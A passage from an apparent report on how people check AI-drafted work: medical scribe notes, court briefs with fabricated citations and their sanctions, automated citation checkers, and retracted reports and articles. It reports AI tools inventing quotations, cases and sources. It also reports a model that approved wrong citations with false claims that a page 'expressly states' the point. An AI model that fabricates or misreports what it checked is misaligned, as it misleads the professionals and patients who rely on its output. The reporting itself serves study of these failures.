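The same audit found six drafts with omissions. The six doctors had left out the same item in 21 of the 36 notes they wrote for those cases without AI. Song and colleagues infer that the missing details were not important for safety. That may be true, but a doctor who doesn't think to include a detail is also unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it. The audit does not report how many of the omissions survived editing.

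A draft prompts the doctor to remember only what it includes. Suppose a patient mentions weight loss near the end of a visit about a sore knee, and the AI scribe leaves it out. The doctor reads an accurate, tidy account of the knee, and nothing in it brings the weight loss to mind. By the afternoon, after a dozen other patients, the doctor may have forgotten it.

To catch omissions, the doctor could list the patient's complaints, any medication changes and the tests ordered, and only then open the draft and look for each item. This would use some of the time the scribe saves. The Irvine clinicians described doing something similar for "pertinent negatives", symptoms the patient said were absent. Whether a patient with a headache has a stiff neck can matter a great deal, but scribes often left out the answer if it was no.

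Clinicians sometimes can't tell that a note is missing information because they never received it themselves. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. The scribes carried 55% and 60% of the mistakes into their notes, most often when the interpreter had left something out. In one case, a patient said "I do not hear that well" and the interpreter did not pass it on. A doctor who checks the note against memory will find that they agree, because both depend on the interpreter. To find the omission, someone who understands the patient's language would have to listen to the recording.

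### What happens to an error after signing

Once a clinician signs a note, other people treat it as a record of what happened. Sorin and Klang (*AI Scribe Safety*, 2026) point out that another clinician may copy it into a later note, a referral letter may summarize it, and billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may draw on it. Errors spread through electronic records by copying long before AI scribes existed, but scribes add a new source of errors.

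The Davis draft that wrongly said a patient had diabetes shows how this could happen. Nothing suggests that the physician missed this particular error, but suppose the physician signs the draft and a billing clerk adds a code for diabetes. Six months later, an AI tool summarizes the record for a surgeon and lists diabetes among the patient's conditions. The surgeon looks for confirmation and finds the diagnosis in both the note and the billing data.

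The surgeon now has three documents that agree, but none is independent evidence because all of them come from the same wrong sentence. A blood test or a conversation with the patient would provide independent evidence. The original recording might also resolve the question, if the scribe has not deleted it.

If a clinician signs a note that leaves out breathlessness, Sorin and Klang warn, the next clinician may not know that the patient ever mentioned it. Later summaries will leave it out as well, so comparing the documents won't reveal the omission.

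Correcting the original note doesn't correct a surgeon's summary or a billing code already based on it, and each reuse makes it harder to find every copy. Nobody can yet say how far a typical error spreads. Sorin and Klang call for studies that follow errors from the visit through drafts, signed notes, referrals and AI summaries, and that record whether anyone corrected them.

Some errors reach patients' records. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found AI scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses in Britain's National Health Service. The service was using 27 scribes, and regulators treated none as a medical device.

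### Do the drafts help on balance?

The best-supported benefit is relief for clinicians. O'Kane and colleagues reviewed 57 studies and found that writing time and self-reported burden usually fell, though most of the studies had no control group. In the largest multi-site survey, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout dropped from 50.6% to 29.4%, but some of that drop may have had other causes.

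Studies with comparison groups found smaller effects. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. Lukac and colleagues ran a randomized trial of two scribes, only one of which saved more time than usual practice. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout but continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies, according to Cheng's (2026) summary of the trial, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*.

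A tired doctor writing unaided also makes mistakes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which nurses left half of the patient problems they had discussed aloud undocumented. They also report a direct comparison in which AI systems omitted less than clinicians but invented more. A signed AI-drafted note should therefore be compared with the note the same clinician would have written without a draft.

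Few studies compare AI-drafted notes with notes clinicians write themselves. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports a test in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were which, scored the human notes higher in every case. But no clinician had corrected the AI drafts, and the clinicians worked from recordings, which a doctor writing up notes in the evening does not have.

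A smaller study, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found the opposite. It compared 18 pairs of notes for the same appointments, and the AI notes scored higher on average, 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6. They were better organized and more thorough, but slightly less accurate. A note can therefore get a higher overall score for being well organized even if it contains more errors.

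The Seoul study comes closest to the right comparison. Its six doctors wrote notes for all 50 cases unaided and, an hour later, edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other emergency physicians rated the unaided notes, the raw drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

| | Written unaided | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
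| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Median writing time | 69.5 seconds | not applicable | 32.0 seconds |

The edited notes were better than the unaided ones on every measure and took less than half the time. The doctors' editing shortened the drafts, but raters judged the edited versions slightly less complete and less correct. However, the editing also removed a fabricated procedure in five of six cases. Such a rare error hardly affects average ratings, though it could matter more to a patient than all the other differences in the table.

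Several limitations weaken the result. The doctors had written up each case before they saw the draft, which would have made the second round faster and perhaps better. The raters agreed only modestly about correctness. When Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first look at a case, the edited notes were still significantly more useful than the unaided ones, but no longer significantly more correct or complete. The model also worked from written records, which avoids the misheard words and confused speakers that can cause errors in a scribe's notes.

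For messages, Hu and colleagues describe a comparison in which Tailor and colleagues had 13 retina specialists evaluate answers to 21 typical patient questions. Answers an expert produced with GPT-4's help scored higher for quality than those by experts or AI alone. This result also favors AI drafts, though it comes from only 21 questions in one specialty.

Whether drafts reduce errors depends on how many the clinician catches. Let *h* be the share of unaided notes that contain an error, *e* the share of drafts that do, and *d* the share of faulty drafts that the clinician repairs. If the clinician adds no new errors, drafts leave fewer faulty notes than unaided writing only when

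*e*(1 − *d*) < *h*, or in other words *d* > 1 − *h*/*e*

A comparison by Palm and colleagues, written by a scribe vendor and cited by Fox and colleagues, found fabrications in 31% of AI drafts and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same visits. At those rates, clinicians would have to fix more than 35% of the drafts that contain fabrications for the scribe to reduce the number of notes with them.

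The doctors in Biro's simulation caught about 33% of errors. At that rate, 20.7% of signed notes would contain a fabrication, slightly more than if physicians had written them unaided. At the five-in-six detection rate from Seoul, the figure would be about 5%, which is below the unaided rate. Neither detection rate comes from visit notes that clinicians signed in a working clinic.

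## Lawyers and judges checking AI-generated citations

A legal brief goes straight to an opponent with a reason to attack it and a judge with the power to reject it, whereas a hospital note may go years without anyone testing it. Judges also publish what they find, often in detail, so readers can trace how a particular false claim got past a particular check. Most of the cases below come from US federal courts.

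### The four claims in a citation

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and each citation contains several claims. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer, used an AI tool to draft a brief for John Farris, who was appealing a sentence increase he had received for leading others in drug trafficking. The brief cited *United States v. Washington*, 715 F.3d at 985, a 2013 decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky. According to the brief, the court had reversed a similar increase and held that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient".

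The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) records what the judges found when they looked this up. The citation makes four claims:

1. The case exists. It does.
2. The reference leads to it. "715 F.3d" means volume 715 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and *Washington* begins there on page 975.
3. The quotation is in it. It is not, and the judges could find no relevant authority with the same or substantially similar words.
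4. The case supports the point. It does the opposite, because the court in *Washington* upheld the increase.

Anyone who stopped after the second check would have approved the citation.

*Who Checks the Citations?*, a 2026 paper by the Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, sorts the citation errors that courts have discussed into five types. That is one more than the number of claims in the list, because the paper treats wrong page numbers ("pincite" errors) as a separate type.

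| Type of error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | Searching for the case |
| Case name mismatch | A database number given for *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Looking up the reference and comparing the names |
| Incorrect pincite | Page 511 cited instead of page 514 | Opening the cited page |
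| Verbatim misquote | A quotation attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* that is not in the decision | Searching the opinion for the words |
| Content misrepresentation | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on defamation that it does not discuss | Reading the opinion |

A database lookup is enough for the first two types, while the other three require the text of the opinion, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

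Citing a real case for something it does not say can be the most damaging type of error. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a brief that cited the Supreme Court case *United States v. Alvarez* to show that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements. The main opinion in *Alvarez* rejects the idea that false speech as a category is presumptively unprotected. Because the case is famous and easy to find, a reader who checked only that it existed would have trusted the brief more.

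### Six hours of work on an AI draft

Haste only partly explains Howe's errors. One of his staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company behind the legal database Westlaw, and the tool produced a first draft of a brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to it in the same file, and repeated the process for a second brief. He had practiced law for 40 years, and no court had disciplined him.

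After those hours, the brief still contained three false quotations and two misstated decisions. Besides *Washington*, it attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines a sentence that is not there. It also quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone. In the real case, the defendant conceded that he had been a director and supervisor, and the court ruled for him on how to count the people involved. Howe had improved a draft without verifying it, much like the doctors in the message simulation who edited a reply and left the error in.

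The judges suspected that Howe had used AI before they had checked any cases, because he had accidentally filed the brief under the name "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then ordered him to produce a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain any discrepancies, which in effect made him do the checking he had skipped.

Although Howe promptly admitted everything, the Sixth Circuit refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred his conduct for possible discipline. It also rejected the idea that the errors were excusable because the cases he cited were real. Farris, who was not at fault, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

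### Where a large firm's review failed

Howe worked in a small office, but Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, made similar mistakes despite having far more people and written procedures. On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for the liquidators of companies in the Prince Group. Nine days later the partner Andrew Dietderich apologized to the court's chief judge, Martin Glenn, for AI fabrications and other errors in the motion.

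His letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), describes several safeguards:

- Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and the firm tracked who had done so. The training taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything".
- The office manual required them to check independently every answer and citation that an AI tool gave them.
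- A separate policy required a review of the legal citations in the firm's work, whether or not AI was involved.
- Nothing could go to a court without professional judgment and oversight.

The lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy. The citation review should have caught the resulting errors, but it missed them, along with others that seem to have been at least partly human. A reviewer who opened each cited document would probably have found both kinds, because comparing a citation with its source can expose an error whether a person or an AI made it. Dietderich does not explain who carried out the review or how they checked the citations. The only step he says the firm tracks is the training, and a record that a lawyer was warned about AI errors does not show that anyone opened the cited cases.

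The firm's list of corrections covers 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many corrections change a page number, and others replace or remove quotations. One changes the volume, page and year of a citation to *In re Soundview Elite*. Another deletes a passage that attributed the words "on an ex parte basis" (without hearing the other side) to section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code. That passage was part of the argument for granting emergency relief without notice. Accuracy matters more than usual in such a motion because no opponent is there to point out a false quotation to the judge.

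A rival firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors and told Sullivan & Cromwell a week after the filing. Boies Schiller had made AI errors of its own in a 2025 case and had later failed to catch some in a filing by another firm on its side, according to the lawyer David Lat, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026).

Sullivan & Cromwell then rechecked everything else it had filed in the case. It found no further AI errors, but found clerical mistakes and one place where it had confused one legal provision with another. It listed these too and filed a corrected motion. This correction was thorough by the standards of the cases below, because the firm looked for errors that nobody had yet reported.

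### What the rules require

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs filings in federal trial courts. By signing or filing a paper, a lawyer or self-represented party certifies that existing law, or a serious case for changing it, supports the paper's legal arguments, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The signer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Bankruptcy courts have a similar rule, and appeals courts rely on their own disciplinary rules and their inherent power to punish abuse.

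Lawyers are responsible for checking the citations in any document they sign, whatever tool produced the draft. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order disciplining two immigration lawyers in California, the Ninth Circuit treated the violation as occurring when a lawyer signs and files the document. A lawyer who invents a case breaks the same rules as one who copies an invented case from a chatbot.

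The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adapted, advises in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that the appropriate amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. It sets no numerical standard for what is reasonable. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The opinion is stricter about court filings, for which lawyers must review the output, including its citations, and correct misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and any failure to mention controlling authority.

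None of the four checks would reveal the last item, which is an omission. A brief can cite real cases accurately but leave out a later case that overruled them.

It makes sense to treat contracts and court papers differently because a spot check can prove little. A tool that passed a test on 20 contracts may still misread the next one, but the client can often correct the mistake later. A false citation in a brief may decide a case, so the Sixth Circuit expects lawyers to check the accuracy of "every citation".

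Courts disagree on whether to require a special certificate with filings. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, once proposed that filers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI-generated text. Many of the 13 comments it received argued that existing rules already covered the problem, and the court dropped the proposal, as its chief judge recounts in Elrod (2026), *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Florida adopted a rule in 2026 on certifying the authorities in a filing. A certificate makes the duty to check citations harder to overlook and a false assurance easier to punish. But a lawyer willing to sign a brief without reading the cases could also sign a certificate without reading them.

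### Opponents and judges as challengers

The opposing side has the strongest motive to find a false citation. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff noticed that a federal prosecutor's response contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented several decisions. The court checked and confirmed this.

Opposing lawyers often miss fabricated citations. In *LNU v. Blanche*, a brief cited two non-existent cases, and the government's response mentioned neither. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, the other side apparently learned of the fabricated citations only when the court raised them. The court fined the lawyer who filed them $10,000 (McGuireWoods, *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion*, 2025), but refused to make that lawyer pay the opposing side anything because it had not alerted the court.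 Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, takes this refusal as a hint that lawyers may come to have a duty to courts to check their opponents' citations as well as their own, though the law is unsettled.

Opponents miss errors partly because they may need hours to check a page of citations that an AI tool can produce in seconds. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, includes a Canadian dispute in which the owner of a small company struggled to work out which of his opponent's cases were real. The tribunal awarded the company 500 Canadian dollars for the wasted time. Many people in his position would have assumed that the cases existed.

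Judges and their clerks are the last check before a false claim becomes part of a ruling, and they sometimes nearly miss one. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two law firms submitted a brief containing AI fabrications to a retired judge who was supervising part of the case. He pointed out two problems, but the lawyers' revised brief still contained six fabrications and did not disclose their source. He found it "scary" that the material had nearly ended up in a judicial order, and the firms had to pay $31,100.

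The lawyers in *Lacey* assumed that the two problems pointed out to them were the only ones. Someone who reports an error has usually checked only part of the document, so one fabricated case is a reason to suspect every other citation from the same source.

### Orders that judges withdrew

Lawyer Ex Machina's *Chag Pesach Semeach/Happy Easter* (2026) summarizes a survey in which 60% of the federal judges who responded had used at least one generative AI tool for judicial work, and 22.4% used one daily or weekly.

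Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers noticed errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company wrote to him that the opinion attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them and misstated the outcomes of other cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public education. The state's lawyers found that his order named the wrong parties and quoted words that were not in the law.

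Both judges explained themselves that October in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley made public. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. In each case, a draft went out before the usual checks. Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft, with copies of the cited cases attached.

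An error in a ruling can spread further than one in a brief because other lawyers can cite the ruling as law. Lawyers in a separate investor lawsuit relied on the CorMedix opinion before Judge Neals withdrew it. Judge Wingate initially replaced his order without explaining where the errors had come from. A reader could have compared the two versions to see what had changed, but would not have known to check the rest of the order more closely.

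### How candor affected the penalty

In *Fletcher*, the lawyer Heather Hersh filed a reply brief in an appeal over sanctions against a colleague. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact in the brief. One misrepresentation was the claim that the other side had never served a formal motion for sanctions, when it had. Searching a case database would not have exposed that error, because the evidence was in the court's own file.

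Hersh replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the databases she named and could not find the false quotations in the summaries there. She did not admit to using AI until they asked her directly, and then said it had helped her organize her arguments. Elrod concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief and that Hersh had verified none of it. The court fined her $2,500, and Elrod wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility.

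In *LNU v. Blanche*, the brief from lawyers Mike Sethi and William Rounds cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". Sethi called both typographical errors and asked to substitute *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, real cases with similar names. Neither supported the points the brief had made. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that AI was involved, then conceded that it was possible. He also revealed that someone not yet licensed to practice had written the brief and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases in it. "Eduardo v. Garland" also appeared, with the same reference number, in another of Sethi's briefs.

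The Ninth Circuit fined two attorneys $2,500 each and suspended both from practicing before it for six months, ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports. The court indicated that the penalty might have been lighter if they had frankly admitted the AI errors and apologized at the start.

Other lawyers who owned up did better, but not always:

| Case | What was wrong | How the lawyer responded | Result |
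|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose employment case | One allegedly fabricated case | Corrected it promptly | No sanction for the citation |
| *Benjamin v. Costco* | Five fabricated cases | Admitted it and took training | $1,000 |
| *Farris* | Three false quotations, two misstated decisions | Admitted it when the court asked | No fee, removal from the case, referral for discipline |
| *Fletcher* | 16 false quotations, five other misrepresentations | Blamed public databases | $2,500 |
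| *LNU v. Blanche* | Two fabricated cases, several misquotations and misstated decisions | Blamed typing errors | $2,500 each and six months' suspension |

The San Jose result comes from Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026), and the *Costco* result comes from Charlotin. The cases in the table differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of candor, and Howe lost more than Hersh even though he was far more honest. There is better evidence that candor matters in *Fletcher* and *LNU v. Blanche*, where the judges gave dishonesty as a reason for the size of the penalty.

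Besides punishing lies, this has a practical purpose, because the source of an error determines what else needs checking. If Sethi had really mistyped two references, the judges could have corrected those and trusted the rest. Once they knew that an AI tool had probably invented the references, they had reason to doubt every quotation in that brief and his others. The Ninth Circuit therefore wants lawyers who discover an error to disclose its source immediately to the court and the other side.

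### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material. It had 1,312 cases in the spring of 2026. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) gives a count of 1,333 on 23 April, up from about 90 a year earlier, for what is evidently the same database. Most entries do not involve American lawyers. In February, Elrod counted 239 that did. The rest include cases from other countries and cases involving people who represented themselves.

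Journalists and judges often cite the total as a sign of how bad the problem is, but it measures errors that somebody caught. To enter the database, a false citation has to get past the person who filed it, attract the attention of an opponent or a judge, and then appear in a decision that Charlotin learns about. Roughly,

entries = filings drafted with AI × share with an error × share of those errors noticed × share of noticed errors that reach a recorded decision

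Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted papers in one year and 10% contain a false citation. If courts notice the problem in a tenth of those papers and issue a decision each time, that makes 100 entries. The next year the tools improve and only 5% of papers contain one, but lawyers file 40,000 papers and courts notice the problem in a fifth of the faulty ones. The number of entries rises to 400 although the error rate has halved.

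An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must normally serve the motion on the other side, then wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the challenged document in that time, the error may never appear in a decision.

The database probably also overrepresents fabricated cases, because they are the easiest errors to notice. When judges check a whole brief, other errors are often more common. *Geddes v. Loancare* (2026) recounts an earlier case, *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics*, in which a lawyer had cited two non-existent cases, ten that did not contain the quoted words and twelve that did not support the point. In *Fletcher* the judges listed 21 errors, none of which was a non-existent case. Checking only whether the cases existed would have caught two of the 24 errors in *Tercero* and none of those in *Fletcher*.

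To estimate an error rate, researchers have to check every citation in a known set. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of the free ChatGPT service, from late 2023 to late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names as errors. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models had one of these errors. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

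If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one such error at a rate of 1.23%, and about a 74% chance at 6.57%. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which take longer to look up. Current models may do better, especially with access to a legal database, but the error rate has fallen and then risen before, so a lawyer cannot assume that an upgrade has solved the problem.

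### What automated checking settles

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could do the checking. They took excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022, planted errors of all five types in half of them, and added 300 AI-written summaries of real decisions, most of which were wrong. The systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table shows detection rates for two of the systems on 390 test items.

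| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Share of reported errors that were real | 40.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 caught more errors, but about six in ten of its reports were false alarms. Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors. The two ran in different software, so the gap is not purely a difference between models. Both also worked on short excerpts, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. Even so, the models found more than ten typing errors that careful people had missed in the original briefs, including one that misquoted a Supreme Court decision's "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad".

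A citation can be genuine even if a database search doesn't find it. About 10% of the genuine citations in the briefs were missing from CourtListener. In the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these missing citations as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Opus 4.8 about 11%. The better systems searched for the case elsewhere, such as in another court's opinion that cited it. Commercial databases are more complete, but many people who represent themselves cannot afford them. In Canada, where a free database covers every jurisdiction, one tribunal described checking that a case exists as "a simple search".

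The free copies of many opinions also lack official page numbers, which explains much of the poor performance on pincites. To remove that obstacle, Verma gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the sentence in the brief or opinion. The models detected 93% to 100% of the errors when he had substituted an unrelated case, but when he had changed only the page, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

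The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. In one example, the sentence quoted a doctrine about reading statements in context, but the page discussed competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved it and supplied a supporting quotation that was not on the page. In about two-thirds of the misses that Verma examined, the model's reasons used "expressly states" or "explicitly says" for something the page did not contain. A lawyer who read only those reasons would have found them convincing, just as participants in the CSIRO experiment were convinced when they read an AI explanation instead of the article.

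An ordinary text search, like the quotation checker in the debate experiments, would have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a page cited for a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. Telling the models to look for the quoted words and judge the specific page helped them catch more bad citations, but it also made them reject more valid ones. For GPT-5 on court opinions, the detection rate rose from 55.5% to 68.8% and the false alarm rate from 11.6% to 16.9%.

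Some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the point by chance, because legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. Stronger models have also appeared since. But the results suggest that software can look up whether a case exists, compare its name with the reference and search for a quotation, while a person still needs to decide whether the case supports the point. An accurate quotation may come from a dissent, or from a passage where the judge describes an argument before rejecting it. CourtListener also does not show whether a later court has overruled the decision.

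Lawyers will be tempted to check only the citations the software flags. Suppose a brief has 100 page references and 10 are wrong. At the rates Verma found for GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode on court opinions, the software would flag 6 of the wrong ones and about 12 of the right ones. The lawyer would check 18 references instead of 100, but 4 of the 82 unchecked ones, or about 5%, would be wrong.

Not reading every cited case would save a lot of work on an internal memo, but in a court filing it falls short of the Ninth Circuit's instruction to "read everything cited". In a passage from *LNU v. Blanche* quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the judges held that it is not enough for a lawyer to confirm that the AI tool's cases are real and roughly on topic, and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason".

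## Correcting reports, papers and articles after publication

Readers of a consultant's report, a journal article or a news story have no duty to check it, unlike readers of a court filing, so an error can remain until one of them happens to check. The publisher then has to decide what to change and whom to tell.

Heavy editing does not prevent such errors. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes how his own book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes before he discovered that 26 of its quotations did not hold up. Tracked changes are not evidence that anyone checked what the people quoted had said.

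### KPMG's report on agentic AI

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. The report gave examples of organizations that supposedly used agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, found the errors after an automated search picked out KPMG's report. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* concludes that only 5 of the 45 references accurately point to real sources. The *Financial Times* confirmed the problems, and several organizations described in the report disputed what KPMG had written about them. The bank UBS called the claim that it used agentic AI in investment advice, risk management and compliance "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *A report on the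 benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* (2026). *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Swiss Federal Railways, Britain's National Health Service and Transport for London also disputed their entries. These denials are better evidence than GPTZero's verdicts, because the organizations know what systems they run and GPTZero has a product to sell.

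It is unclear what anyone at KPMG checked. In a statement quoted by Going Concern, an accounting news site, a spokesperson said the firm expects its staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". The statement describes a policy much like Sullivan & Cromwell's, but not what happened with this report. Based on the errors, GPTZero suspects that no human double-checked the citations or the claims. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the AI system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed.

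KPMG corrected the report by taking it down entirely and reviewing how it came to be published. Removing it protects people who had not yet read it. Those who had read it learned that something was wrong, but no list of the false claims is mentioned in press accounts of the withdrawal.

By then, several trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report. Some repeated its claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, although a similar figure was 71% in a KPMG survey published the same month. GPTZero also found ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls errors that spread this way "secondary hallucinations", according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. Taking down the original does not correct these copies. It also makes them harder to check, because readers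 who follow the reference may no longer find the report.

The other three "Big Four" accounting firms have faced reports like those about KPMG. GPTZero has reported invented citations in publications by Deloitte and Ernst & Young, and TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes similar findings about PwC in August 2026.

### A journal commentary with reformatted references

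On 29 September 2025, the American journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a commentary by two researchers in Israel about immune tissue in the membranes around the aging brain, and on 6 July 2026 it retracted the piece. *谁的锅* ("Whose Fault Is It?"), a Chinese article on retractions, summarizes the journal's notice (李 and 梅, 2026).

The journal's editors learned that the commentary contained references nobody could verify. The authors then admitted using Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot to generate formatted references from a list of ID numbers in PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers. They did not check the result before submitting it, and most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases.

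The authors' request looked like a layout job, but it called for titles and author names, which a PubMed ID doesn't contain. Software that looks up the number will return the right record, while a language model that doesn't look it up has to guess. The number is arbitrary, like a stranger's birthday, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to get such facts wrong. Each title, author and year in the output was therefore a new claim that needed checking against PubMed.

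If the authors still had their list of numbers, they could probably have recovered the intended papers within an hour. PNAS still retracted the whole commentary, partly because the authors had also used AI to make its figure. The journal forbids image-generating tools unless the software is the subject of the research. It's therefore unclear from this case whether PNAS would retract an article for badly reformatted references alone.

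The notice explained what had gone wrong and how, which KPMG did not do for its readers. It cannot reach anyone who downloaded the commentary in the nine months before the retraction and never returned to the journal's site.

Other journals have retracted papers for the same fault. *China Population and Development Studies* retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong about two months after publishing it, and the University of Hong Kong said the senior author had asked for the retraction. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* took about eight months to retract a paper by an American high school student who had used AI to find and understand sources without verifying the references. It also found signs that somebody had manipulated the peer review, so its usual checks may not have worked on this paper.

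### A quotation in the New York Times

On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* published an article by its Canada bureau chief that quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech. An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation.

The next day, a reader who could not find the quotation in Poilievre's speeches from March replied to the journalist's Bluesky post to ask where it came from, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The reader had checked the claim against independent evidence but could not change the article. The newspaper corrected it on 1 May, 16 days later. The false quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed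 to Pierre Poilievre*.

The editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), acknowledges the missing check: "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." Newspaper editors can refuse a story, which is one of the criteria for the EU's labeling exemption, but here nobody with that power compared the quotation with the speech before publication.

The *Times* replaced the invented words with real ones from a speech Poilievre gave in April. In its note, it also told readers that he "did not refer to politicians who changed allegiances as turncoats in that speech". Someone who remembered the original article might otherwise have assumed that the newspaper had only tidied up a quotation. The added sentence lets them know which claim to stop repeating, but only if they reopen the article and read to the bottom.

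The newspaper gave no further comment to the Columbia Journalism Review, but emailed its freelance contributors a reminder about material they must not submit, although the bureau chief was not a freelancer. The reminder was more relevant to an earlier case, a freelancer's book review that the *Times* published on 6 January. A reader noticed that it resembled a *Guardian* review of the same novel, and the reviewer admitted that an AI tool had put the *Guardian* material into the draft.

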